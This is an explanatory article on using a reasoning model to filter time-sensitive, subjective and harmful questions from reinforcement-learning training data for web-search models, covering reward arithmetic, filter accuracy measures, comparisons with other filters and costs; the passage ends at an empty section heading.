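# Using a Reasoning Model to Filter Time-Sensitive, Subjective and Harmful Questions out of Training Data

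## Why some training questions are removed before training

Question filtering removes unsuitable questions from a training set before a language model learns from it. People or simple rules can do this, but developers now often use a second language model, called the filter model, to read and label each question. The question pool is the full set of candidate questions before filtering, and the trained model is the model that learns from the questions that remain.

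In *DeepResearcher*, published in April 2025, Zheng, Fu and colleagues trained a fairly small model to answer questions by searching the live web. Before training, they had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, flag three kinds of question for deletion. Time-sensitive questions have correct answers that can change over time. Subjective questions depend on taste, values or opinion. Harmful questions are those that DeepSeek-R1 judges likely to draw a dangerous or offensive answer.

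### How a stored answer becomes a reward

The simplest way to train a model on question-answer pairs is to show it the question and the answer, then adjust it to make that answer more likely to follow the question. In reinforcement learning, the model sees only the question and attempts an answer. A scoring rule compares the attempt with a reference answer stored alongside the question and produces a number called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

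In DeepResearcher, the model makes 16 separate attempts at each question, and in each one it can search and read web pages before giving a final answer. A program gives an attempt −1 if its format is wrong. Otherwise, it gives a score between 0 and 1, calculated as twice the number of words the answer shares with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in the two answers. If the reference answer is "Tim Cook", the reply "Tim Cook" scores 1, "The CEO is Tim Cook" scores 4/7, or about 0.57, and "Steve Jobs" scores 0.

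What counts next is how each attempt did relative to the other fifteen. The training algorithm (group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO) gives every attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in an attempt, including its search queries and reasoning, if the attempt's advantage is positive, and lowers that probability if the advantage is negative. The method can run over tens of thousands of questions because no person has to read anything once the questions and reference answers exist. This also means that nothing during training can catch a bad reference answer.

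### Three ways a question spoils the reward

Zheng and colleagues' example of a time-sensitive question is "Who is the current CEO of Apple?" In April 2025 the answer was Tim Cook, but John Ternus took over on September 1, 2026, according to ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026). Suppose a developer trains a web-searching model on that question with "Tim Cook" still stored as the correct answer. Of 16 attempts, 12 find the news and answer "John Ternus", while four rely on memory or an old page and answer "Tim Cook". The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of −0.58 and each wrong one gets +1.73. Training then reinforces both the wrong answer and whatever led to it, here a habit of not looking things up. If all 16 attempts had found Ternus, every reward and advantage would have been zero,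 and the question would only have wasted computing time.

For *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) had a model audit the questions used to train Search-R1, an earlier search model. The auditing model flagged 12.75% of them as time-sensitive. For a question about the Indian economy's rank by nominal GDP, the stored answer is "seventh", but the correct answer according to the audit is fourth. Search-R1's training became unstable and collapsed after about 160 steps, which Zhang and colleagues blame on faulty reference answers. That is plausible but unproven, because the stable run they compare it with used entirely different, synthetic questions rather than a cleaned copy of the same ones.

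DeepResearcher gives "What is the best smartphone?" as its example of a subjective question, for which the reference answer was never correct. If the stored answer is "iPhone 16 Pro", a well-argued case for a Samsung phone scores 0, while "iPhone 15 Pro" scores 0.67 because two of its three words match. The reward therefore measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer. Over many such questions, the trained model would learn that person's preferences as though they were facts.

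The reference answer to a harmful question can be correct and never go out of date. If the question is "Which two household cleaners make a poisonous gas when mixed?", an attempt that names the right two products scores well. A refusal shares no words with the reference answer and scores 0, so training makes refusals rarer. The scores are correct, but the developer may not want this effect. Not every developer would object, since a poison-control centre prints the same fact as a warning. Time-sensitive and subjective questions are unsuitable because their scores are wrong, while harmful questions are unsuitable only under somebody's content rules, the written or learned standards by which a model or its developer decides what is acceptable.

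### What a good question looks like

OpenAI built SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions, to measure models rather than train them, but automatic grading and automatic rewards both require a stored answer that a correct reply will match. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked human annotators for questions with a single, indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" was unsuitable because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so the question had to ask "which city". The answer also had to stay the same over time. A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season, although annotators could not just add "as of 2023", which the team thought contrived. In addition, a web page had to support the answer, at least one of four attempts by OpenAI's models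 had to be wrong, and the question had to be answerable by the end of 2023.

In the later paper *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) call a question "evergreen" if its answer stays the same over time and "mutable", or time-sensitive, if its answer changes.

Enforcing these criteria took a lot of labour. One annotator wrote each question, and ChatGPT-based classifiers checked it for violations, such as an answer that could change. Any question that failed was sent back for rewriting. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and judged whether it was timeless and had only one answer. If the two annotators disagreed, the question was deleted. Finally, a third annotator answered 1,000 finished questions. Wei and colleagues checked the mismatches by hand, attributed 28 to real faults in the data, and estimated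 the error rate at around 3%.

Even the 3% figure may be optimistic. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes SimpleQA as an industry standard but discards about three-quarters of its questions. Most were removed for reasons other than a wrong answer: they were near-duplicates (119 asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded), their source websites restricted use by AI companies, or they upset the balance of topics. But when the team checked sources for the remaining 1,218 questions, it dropped another 145, or 12%, because the question was ambiguous or the sources did not agree on the stored answer. The gap between 3% and 12% overstates the disagreement, because the earlier steps had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and good models are likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is bad. Still, careful people working in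 pairs let a noticeable number of bad questions through, and their error rate is the fair comparison for any filter model.

### Why a model does the labelling

DeepResearcher's final training set has 80,000 questions, more than eighteen times as many as SimpleQA, and the question pool was even larger. At that scale, the cost of using two annotators per question is hard to justify for a research project.

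Keyword lists take little compute to run, but they remove some questions that should stay and keep some that should go. A rule that deletes questions containing "current" correctly removes the question about Apple, but it also deletes "In what unit do physicists measure electric current?" and keeps the question about India's economy, which contains no time word. A rule against "best" would remove every question that mentions the Academy Award for Best Picture.

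Researchers had begun using models to select training data for other models a couple of years earlier. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to avoid slow, expensive human annotation, and suspected that people would miss answers that were fluent but wrong. They had ChatGPT score 52,002 examples of instructions and responses for accuracy, from 0 to 5, and kept only the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. Human judges then compared a model trained on those examples with one trained on the full set. Over 160 prompts, they preferred the first model's answer 63 times and the second's 33 times, and rated the rest as ties. The model trained on less data did slightly worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where the smaller of its two versions scored 38.8% instead of 40.9%, so some of the deleted examples had apparently been useful.

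The next step was to filter much larger datasets. FineWeb-Edu is a set of educational web text drawn from a collection of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Running a large model over the whole collection would have taken too much compute. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct was used to score 460,000 web pages for educational quality, and how a much smaller classifier, trained to imitate those scores, was then used to filter the whole collection. About 1.3 trillion tokens remained. A test model trained on them scored 37% on MMLU, against 33% for the unfiltered text. Because of how Llama scored pages under that particular prompt, the filtered text also leaned towards education and history and away from business, entertainment and travel. The filtering choice also affected later work. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small language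 model, reports tests of different mixtures of English web text, in which 60% FineWeb-Edu worked well.

These earlier filters rated quality, whereas DeepResearcher's filter model classifies questions by type. For this, the developers chose DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-R1 learned to do this largely through the procedure described above, with 16 attempts per question and rewards for matching known answers in mathematics, code and logic. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this training raised an early version's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

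Written reasoning could plausibly help a model label questions. Whether "How many books has this author published?" is time-sensitive depends on whether the author is still alive, and a model that works that out first has a better chance of choosing the right label. Under the AlpaGasus prompt, ChatGPT gave its score before its explanation, so the explanation could not affect the score. But a model's success at competition mathematics, where answers can be checked, is weak evidence that it has good judgement about taste or harm.

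The other advantage of using a reasoning model is that a developer can define a label in ordinary sentences, then change it by editing a line and running the filter again. Zheng and colleagues define a question as time-sensitive if its answer "may change over time". A question about the best smartphone qualifies, since new phones come out every year. The prompt in *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), a study of outdated test questions, also requires a verifiable factual answer, which excludes "What is the best medicine?" as a matter of opinion. Two filters can therefore use the same label but delete different questions. A filter with the stricter definition and no separate label for subjective questions would leave the smartphone question in the training set.

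### Counting the filter's mistakes

A filter can mistakenly delete a suitable question, called a false removal, or keep an unsuitable one, called a missed question. The table below uses invented counts for a pool of 1,000 questions and treats careful human labels as correct.

| | Unsuitable | Suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removes | 80 | 40 (false removals) | 120 |
| Filter keeps | 20 (missed questions) | 860 | 880 |
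| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of removed questions that were unsuitable, here 80 out of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of unsuitable questions that the filter removed, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The base rate is the share of the pool that is unsuitable, here 10%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the same filter, just as able to tell good questions from bad, runs on a pool of 1,000 questions of which only 2% are unsuitable. It catches 16 of the 20 bad questions but also deletes about 44 of the 980 good ones. Precision drops to about 27%, so nearly three of every four deletions are mistakes. Applying a precision figure from one question pool to another therefore requires knowing both base rates.

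Plain agreement with the human labels is a poor summary for a related reason. In the table the filter and the humans agree on 940 questions, or 94%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a filter that removed nothing would agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

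Chance agreement depends on how many questions the filter and the humans each reject. If the filter removed 12% of questions at random and the humans marked 10% as unsuitable, both would reject 1.2% of questions and both would keep 79.2%, so chance agreement is 80.4%. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the filter that removes nothing.

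Kappa can be higher even when raw agreement is lower, because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, automated labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims (90.3%), with a kappa of 0.87. There were four possible labels, and these two figures imply chance agreement of only about 28%.

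## How the filter works, from prompt to deletion

DeepResearcher filters questions in two stages. First, DeepSeek-R1 labels every question, and the developers keep only the ones it labels "good". Then the base model (the model before this training) tries to answer the remaining questions without searching, and the developers delete any that it gets right. The base model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Alibaba.

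### The question pool

Zheng and colleagues took their questions from four public datasets released between 2017 and 2020. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, and TriviaQA contains quiz questions. One web page is usually enough to answer either kind. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain "multi-hop" questions, which need facts from several pages. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar search model trained on three of these datasets and gives example questions. One from Natural Questions is "When did the first tourist travel into space?" Another, from 2WikiMultiHopQA, asks for the maternal grandfather of Princess Anna Elisabeth Louise of Brandenburg-Schwedt, so a model has to identify her mother before it can look up the mother's father.

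By April 2025 the reference answers were roughly five to eight years old, but the trained model would search the web as it was that month. Some of those answers had probably gone out of date.

### One prompt, four labels

DeepSeek-R1 receives each question inside a prompt of about a hundred words, which defines each fault in one line. The prompt uses the phrase "may change over time" to define time-sensitive questions. A question is harmful if its answer "may be harmful or offensive", and subjective if its answer "may be subjective and not based on facts". DeepSeek-R1 must write one of four values between a pair of tags: time_sensitive, harmful, subjective or good. "Good" means the question has none of the three faults. A program can then read the value and delete every question not marked good.

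All three definitions contain the word "may", which sets a low bar for deletion. In the main text, Zheng and colleagues describe removing "highly subjective" questions, but the prompt covers any question whose answer might be subjective. For example, "Who is the villain in *Macbeth*?" is much less a matter of taste than which smartphone is best, but a reader could defend more than one answer. The model might therefore delete it under the prompt, even though it probably isn't "highly subjective".

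The definition of harm applies to the answer, not the question. "Which poison killed Socrates?" is a standard quiz question with the answer "hemlock". DeepSeek-R1 alone determines whether naming a poison counts as a harmful answer.

Some questions fit two labels, but the model can assign only one, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them. The smartphone question is both subjective and time-sensitive, and "What is the fastest way to lose ten kilos?" is arguably both subjective and harmful. The choice doesn't affect deletion, since every question not labelled "good" is deleted. It matters if a developer later wants to relax one rule. For example, a team that finds a way to keep its answers up to date might restore everything labelled time_sensitive, including any harmful questions that were given that label.

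*Researchy Questions* (2024), an older dataset of complex questions for web-searching models, avoids the problem by using a model to score each question from 0 to 10 on several separate scales, including subjectivity and harm. Developers can then choose a cutoff for subjectivity and change it later without running the model again. DeepResearcher's prompt has no such scale and no label for "unsure".

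### What DeepSeek-R1 has to guess

The prompt does not include today's date. This doesn't matter for "Who is the current CEO of Apple?", which is time-sensitive on any date, but whether some other questions are time-sensitive depends on what has already happened. If an author died after DeepSeek-R1's training data ended, the model will treat the number of books they wrote as something that could still change, and may delete a question whose answer is now fixed. The prompt also sets no limit on how far in the future a change can be. The last person to walk on the Moon has been the same since 1972, but that answer "may change over time" too.

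Worked examples can settle some of these cases without a longer definition. *Shared Doubt* (2026), a study of how to estimate language models' confidence, includes a yes-or-no filter for time-sensitive questions with six examples of each kind. A question about the French president's age is labelled time-sensitive and one about Argentina's capital is not, even though countries occasionally move their capitals. A filter model can infer from this pair that a remote possibility of change does not make a question time-sensitive. DeepResearcher's labelling prompt has no examples.

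The prompt also omits the reference answer, so DeepSeek-R1 can judge whether a question is the kind that goes out of date, but not whether its stored answer is wrong. For example, a question about a river's length should be labeled "good" under this prompt even if the number stored with it is wrong.

The last gap is that the prompt does not state any policy that a question could violate, although Zheng and colleagues write that they eliminate "potentially harmful or policy-violating content". DeepSeek-R1's decisions depend only on the words "harmful or offensive" and whatever standards it absorbed in training. A different filter model could apply different standards when given the same prompt.

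### Ten attempts without search

The second stage is meant to remove questions that a model can answer from memory. The model can earn the reward on these questions without searching, so it learns little about search from them. For each question that passed the first stage, the developers sampled ten short answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without web access. If any of the ten contained the reference answer, they deleted the question.

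This probably removed many questions. In the paper's evaluation, a baseline that reasoned without any outside text correctly answered 48% of TriviaQA questions, 32% of Natural Questions, and about 28% and 27% of the two multi-hop sets. These figures are for test questions, not the training pool, but a model would get more questions right at least once in ten attempts than in a single attempt. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training language models, applies nearly the same rule with eight attempts, which removes about a quarter of its search questions.

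Ten attempts give a model many chances to guess the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random will be wrong in all ten attempts only once in 1,024 times. DeepResearcher's instructions to the trained model include a rule for answering yes-or-no questions, so such questions presumably occur. The second stage would delete most of them even if the model were only guessing.

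The second stage also happens to delete some outdated questions that the first stage misses, because the base model gives the same old answer. If DeepSeek-R1 had missed the Apple question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would very likely have answered "Tim Cook" from memory, matching the reference answer and causing the question to be deleted anyway. But the second stage raises the share of questions whose reference answers were wrong from the start, because the base model rarely gives the same wrong answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers. If the base model correctly answers 400 of the other 950 and matches none of the wrong answers, 600 questions remain and the share with wrong reference answers rises from 5% to 8.3%.

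After both stages, Zheng and colleagues built a training set of 80,000 questions, with 10,000 each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA and 30,000 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They chose these proportions to favour multi-hop questions, so the counts don't show how many questions the filter deleted from each dataset.

The paper does not report how many questions each label removed, whether any person checked the labels, or how the same model performs when trained without the filter. Any estimate of the filter's precision or recall therefore has to come from other work. Checking by hand is feasible at this scale. For *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trains a model to ask good questions about research papers, the developers read a random sample of about 1,000 questions after every filtering stage. They found many remarks about grammar and formatting, so they added a stage in which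 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash removed 41,000 irrelevant questions, and then another stage for the remaining opinionated ones.

DeepResearcher's filter could also have been much stricter without leaving the developers short of questions. According to Wan and colleagues, DeepResearcher trained for only 34 steps. Each step uses 256 questions, so the run needed at most 8,704 of the 80,000, or about 11%. Wrongly deleting some questions at this stage therefore hardly affects the supply, but it can still do damage if those questions have something in common.

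### How other filters differ

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, train models to forecast real events, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 will be between 84 and 85°F. The model makes its forecast, a program collects the outcome the next day, and the model receives a reward only after that. Under DeepResearcher's prompt, a question about an event that has not happened yet would be an obvious candidate for deletion, but FutureWorld's developers want exactly such questions. Changing facts make the reward wrong only if the reference answer is out of date, and FutureWorld collects the reference answer after the event.

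Han and colleagues use three separate filters, all run by ByteDance's model seed-1.6. The filters check whether public evidence can settle the question, whether the outcome matters in the real world, and whether the question is safe to publish. A flag from any one filter removes the question. Keeping the filters separate makes it easy to see which rule caused a deletion, but their errors accumulate. If each filter wrongly flagged 5% of suitable questions, independently of the others, the three together would delete about 14% of them. The filter model also receives a short background description where one exists, which helps it judge without a web search. The developers withhold this description from the model they are training so that it gets no hints.

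*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) builds a test set from questions that people posted with photographs on Korean websites. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter the questions for safety, objectivity and time-sensitivity. Unlike DeepResearcher's prompt, the safety prompt states content rules, which exclude politicians, parties and elections, religious advocacy or criticism, discrimination, self-harm and sexual material. Because the rules are stated, a reader can disagree with them, for example because they delete a plain factual question about who won an election.

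The filters removed 49.6% of 86,052 questions, but the counts for individual websites look odd. A fitness forum, a business forum and a biology forum, with more than 23,000 questions between them, lost none. The filters kept 30% of the questions from the coding sites, 30% from a hardware forum and one third from the largest general site, each exact to the nearest question. It is hard to see how one set of filters, applied evenly, would produce these counts. The total may be right, but it is a poor guide to how much such filters would remove from other data.

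*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) aims to produce a model that has no information from after a chosen date, so that economists can test its forecasts on later events. OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano labels each training example 0 for timeless or 1 for "time-aware". The prompt defines the second label as facts that could become outdated, but its examples of that label include the statement that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, which will always be true. Excluding that statement makes sense for this purpose, because a model with a 2020 cutoff should have no information about 2024. For DeepResearcher, however, "Which city hosted the 2024 Olympics?" would be an ideal question. A developer who used the Kelly prompt to clean a question pool would delete many of the questions whose answers are most stable.

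The examples also conflict. The introduction of a feature in version 18 of React, a programming tool, counts as timeless because it is a historical fact, but Google's announcement of Gemini 2.0 in December 2024 counts as time-aware even though it is also a historical fact.

Of 742,055 examples, 660,421 remained. The 11% loss may include examples that the developers dropped for being too long or not in English. The loss varied widely between datasets. One collection of mathematics problems lost 0.4%, and the largest collection of instruction-following examples lost 15%.

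In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to filter 40,000 Quora questions for an experiment on which tasks language models prefer. The model labelled each question by type and topic, then read it again with its labels and decided separately whether it was "trash" and whether it was harmful. It flagged 5,319 questions as trash and 1,864 as harmful, and 34,405 passed both checks.

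The filter deleted 5,595 questions, but the two flags add up to 7,183, so 1,588 questions must have received both. DeepResearcher's single label would not allow this calculation. The overlap covers 85% of the questions flagged as harmful, so the harm check on its own removed only 276. This may be because the prompt counts a question as trash if a model could not readily answer it, and Gemini may treat a question it would refuse as one it cannot answer. A question also counted as trash if the labels from the earlier step did not fit it, so Gemini's own labelling mistakes probably removed some good questions. As in DeepResearcher, the harm rule mentions "content policies" without listing any.

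The table compares the five designs. A dash means that the description of the filter includes no such check or figure.

| Work | Filter model | Labels or tests | Prompts | Human check | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | time-sensitive, harmful, subjective, good | one | none reported | not reported |
| Han and colleagues | seed-1.6 | can be settled, matters, safe | three | — | — |
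| Choi and colleagues | GPT-4o | safety, objectivity, time | three | seven people reviewed later survivors | 49.6% |
| Kelly and colleagues | gpt-5-nano | timeless or time-aware | one | — | 11.0%, possibly including other filters |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | trash, harmful | one | a person picked 180 questions from the survivors | 14.0% |

Only Zheng, Han and Kelly and their colleagues were preparing training data. Choi and colleagues were building a test, and Wang and colleagues a set of questions for a study, so it was practical for both groups to have people read the remaining questions. Those people did not review the deleted questions, where any false removals would be.

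### Filters that check the answer

Several teams that train search models now test the question and the reference answer together. Wan and colleagues gave both to Gemini-2.5-Pro and had it remove questions that were badly formed or ambiguous, or whose reference answers were wrong or incomplete. It removed 62% of the questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, three of DeepResearcher's four sources.

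Some of the 62% of questions that Gemini rejected were still usable. One asks where the film *The Beach* was shot, with the Thai island of Koh Phi Phi as the reference answer. Gemini rejected it because the crew also filmed in Phuket and Bangkok. A model that answered "Phuket" would unfairly score 0, but most attempts would name the island, so the reward would usually work. Another rejected question asks about "the cast member" of a film without saying which one, and nobody could answer that reliably. Neither fault makes a question time-sensitive, subjective or harmful, so both questions could properly pass DeepResearcher's filter as "good". Even if half of Gemini's rejections were mistaken, about three in ten questions in this pool had a fault that DeepResearcher's prompt does not cover.

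*LiteResearcher* (2026) generates new questions from sources such as Wikipedia and BBC News. Its filter model keeps a question-answer pair only if it meets seven conditions. A question about a changing fact can pass if it states a specific time. For example, "Who was the CEO of Apple in March 2025?" could stay because its answer will not change. The SimpleQA paper describes this kind of repair as contrived, but a training question does not have to sound natural to produce a correct reward.

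A more direct method is to have a model check each question against the live web. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to try to answer 75,372 questions with live web search. It kept a question only if the model's answer agreed with the reference answer and current web pages supported it. Of these questions, 16,855 (22%) passed. This method catches outdated answers, ambiguous questions and missing web pages without having to define any of them. It also deletes sound questions that are too hard for the model doing the search, and the total does not separate these from the flawed ones. A pass is also valid only for the day of the test. The Apple question with the answer "Tim Cook" would have passed in August 2026, but the answer would have been wrong on September 1.

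This method deletes questions that a model fails to answer even when it can search, whereas DeepResearcher's second stage deletes those a model can answer without searching. Some teams remove both the easiest and the hardest questions. *HybridResearcher* (2026), which combines web search with database queries, started with 21,000 generated tasks and dropped those that its model always or never solved. A second model then removed tasks with ambiguous answers or conflicting sources. These filters and one further stage left about 700 tasks. Wan and colleagues ran 256 attempts per question and kept questions from the older datasets only if between 2.5% and 50% of the attempts were correct. Attempts would rarely match a wrong reference answer even 2.5% of the time, so a lower limit of this kind removes many questions with wrong answers without anyone labeling them.

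### What it costs to label 300,000 questions

A model provider charges separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. The total is:

cost = number of questions × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

DeepResearcher's prompt is roughly 150 tokens long, and each question adds about 20, so a model reads about 51 million tokens to filter 300,000 questions. A small model that writes only the label needs about 10 output tokens per question, or 3 million in total. A reasoning model writes 93 million, assuming it adds 300 tokens of reasoning per question.

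The prices below are round figures for illustration. The small model costs a fifth as much per token, the ratio Wan and colleagues give for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to Gemini-2.5-Flash.

| | Reasoning model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 51 million | 51 million |
| Output tokens | 93 million | 3 million |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.00 | $0.40 |
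| Total cost | $211.50 | $6.30 |

The reasoning model costs about 34 times as much. A factor of five comes from its higher price per token, and the remaining factor of almost seven comes from the reasoning it writes. The result depends heavily on the assumed length of that reasoning. At 1,000 tokens per question, the cost rises to about $630.

Both sums are small compared with the alternatives. A person who took 20 seconds per question would need about 1,670 hours to label the whole pool, though only five and a half hours for a sample of 1,000. Training on a question also uses far more tokens than labelling it. Early in training, the model built by Wan and colleagues wrote about 4,000 tokens per attempt. At that length, DeepResearcher's 16 attempts at one question would total 64,000 tokens, while a reasoning model would use fewer than 500 to label it.

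Cost is therefore a weak reason for keeping the prompt so short. Adding the date and the reference answer would take perhaps 20 more tokens per question, or $3 for the whole pool at the reasoning model's price. Labelling every question five times and taking the majority label, as HybridResearcher does when scoring answers, would bring the total to a little over $1,000.

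## Labelling questions whose answers change over time

A time-sensitive question does no harm as long as its stored answer is still right. TriviaQA, one of DeepResearcher's four source datasets, asks for "the name of the current Attorney General for England and Wales", and its reference answer is Dominic Grieve. Pletenev and colleagues list this among the outdated questions they found in popular datasets, and give Richard Hermer as the correct answer in 2025. Grieve had left the job in July 2014, three years before TriviaQA came out, so the reference answer was already wrong at release. The corrected answer is now outdated too, because Ellie Reeves succeeded Hermer in July 2026. *Attorney General and Solicitor General sworn in to their roles* (2026), from the Attorney General's Office, announced her swearing-in on October 1.

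### One stale answer among sixteen attempts

Suppose that in 2025 a web-searching model makes 16 attempts at this question during training. Fifteen find Hermer's name and score 0. One lands on an old page, answers "Dominic Grieve" and scores 1. The average reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(0.0625 × 0.9375), or about 0.242. The advantages are then:

stale attempt: (1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242 ≈ +3.87

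each correct attempt: (0 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242 ≈ −0.26

In the Apple example, four of the 16 attempts gave the stale name, and each got an advantage of +1.73. If p is the share of attempts that give the stale answer, the advantage of each is √((1 − p) ÷ p), so a rarer stale answer is reinforced more strongly each time it appears. If only one attempt in 16 gave it, that attempt would get +3.87, although the total across attempts would be smaller than with four (3.87 against 6.93). This is useful on a hard question with a sound reference answer, because training should reinforce a single success among 16 attempts, but a single wrong answer is reinforced just as strongly when the reference answer is out of date.

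Partial credit does not reduce the advantage. Pletenev and colleagues give the stored name as "Dominick Grieve". If TriviaQA spells it that way, an attempt with the usual spelling matches one of the two words and scores 0.5. But the average and standard deviation also halve, so the advantage is still +3.87.

The question is harmless only in groups where none of the 16 attempts gives the outdated name. If each attempt has a 5% chance of giving it, at least one will in 56% of groups.

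DeepResearcher's second stage deletes questions that the base model can answer from memory, but this does little to remove questions whose stored answers are very old. If the stored answer for the Attorney General is Grieve, a model might name any of his successors. That name won't match the stored answer, so the question stays in the dataset.

An older experiment suggests that training on outdated answers has lasting effects. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) tested a system that answers questions by looking up passages in Wikipedia. The system had been trained on Natural Questions, whose answers date from about 2018, and was then given a February 2021 copy of Wikipedia without retraining. It correctly answered 26.6% of time-sensitive questions whose answers had stayed the same since 2018, but only 11.5% of those whose answers had changed. Further training on newer answers raised accuracy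 on the changed questions to 17.2%. Outdated training answers probably explain only part of the gap, because some of the changed facts may have been harder to find. The system also learned from example answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a model that learns from rewards, like DeepResearcher's.

### How well models recognise these questions

Pletenev and colleagues built EverGreenQA, the most direct test of the label. Most of its 4,757 questions came from people using an AI chat assistant, and trained linguists labelled each one evergreen or mutable. The team added 1,449 generated questions, which the linguists also checked, and translated everything to cover seven languages. The linguists generally treated a fact as evergreen if it had not changed for 20 to 30 years. Under that rule, the identity of the last person to walk on the Moon is evergreen.

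Twelve language models then labelled the 1,270 test questions. Each saw ten worked examples, five of each kind, and an instruction to think about the question before answering. The results are weighted F1 scores. The F1 score for one label combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Weighted F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores, weighted by the number of test questions with each label. The table shows a selection of results, averaged over the seven languages.

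| Labeller | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| EG-E5, a small classifier trained on EverGreenQA | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.761 |
| Random guessing | 0.637 |
| Phi-3 medium, long-context version | 0.366 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the one more than twice as large, so size is a poor guide here. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two labels were equally common. Its actual score of 0.637 suggests that roughly three-quarters of the test questions share one label, which makes GPT-4.1's 0.807 less impressive than it looks. The score also combines both labels, so it doesn't show how many time-sensitive questions GPT-4.1 missed.

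EG-E5 had an advantage over the other models because it was trained on 3,487 questions that the same linguists had labelled. On FreshQA, a dataset that other researchers labelled, it scored 0.848. Pletenev and colleagues give no FreshQA scores for the large models, so it isn't clear that EG-E5 would still beat them there. Still, EG-E5's lead fits an earlier result. Zhang and Choi trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to do a similar job, and it agreed with their final labels on 93.8% of test questions. A new group of crowdworkers agreed with those labels on 94% of a sample of 50. Much of the task seems to be learning which questions a particular group of people counts as having changing answers, and a short prompt conveys that badly.

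Pletenev and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty could replace the labelling prompt, on the theory that models hesitate over facts that keep changing. Neither of the two standard uncertainty measures they tried had a correlation above 0.35 with the linguists' labels for any model.

The error analysis covers only EG-E5. The classifier made both kinds of error on questions with superlatives. It labelled "What is the biggest star in the sky?" evergreen, although astronomers revise that record, and "How long did the shortest war in history last?" mutable. It treated the number of works Stephen King has written as fixed, although he is still writing. It also wrongly labelled questions about recent years mutable, including one about the best actor of 2024. Labelling evergreen questions mutable, which would make a filter remove them by mistake, was twice as common as the opposite error.

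A larger model would probably label the question about the shortest war correctly. The mistakes about living people and recent years are harder to avoid without up-to-date information. A question's grammar doesn't reliably show which label is right. *Shared Doubt* gives "when does prentis come back to criminal minds" as an example of a question that is not time-sensitive. The question is in the present tense, but the episode has a fixed place in the series.

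None of the twelve models was a reasoning model, so the scores are only an indirect guide to DeepSeek-R1. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) provides some newer evidence about reasoning models, though on a different task. It tested eight frontier models on people who had died or left office after the models' training data ended, such as the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026. When asked directly whether such a person was alive, models that could search the web and reason at length were almost always right. But when a user wanted, say, veteran British computer scientists to write a foreword, the models often recommended someone who had died. Accuracy was a median of 27.5 points lower on these indirect requests. The drop was smaller, at 15 points, for people who had left office, and Phukan and colleagues think this is because models treat officeholders as likely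 to change.

A filter model that reads "How many books has Tony Hoare written?" is in a similar position, because nothing in the question prompts it to check whether Hoare is alive. More reasoning did help in *BlindToChange*, where the median drop for deaths was larger at low effort, at 40.5 points. But part of the benefit came from searching more. In one setup, GPT-5.4 searched on fewer than half of the indirect requests about deaths at low effort, and on 97.5% at high effort. As a filter, DeepSeek-R1 could get this part of the benefit only if the developers gave it a search tool.

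### How many questions are time-sensitive

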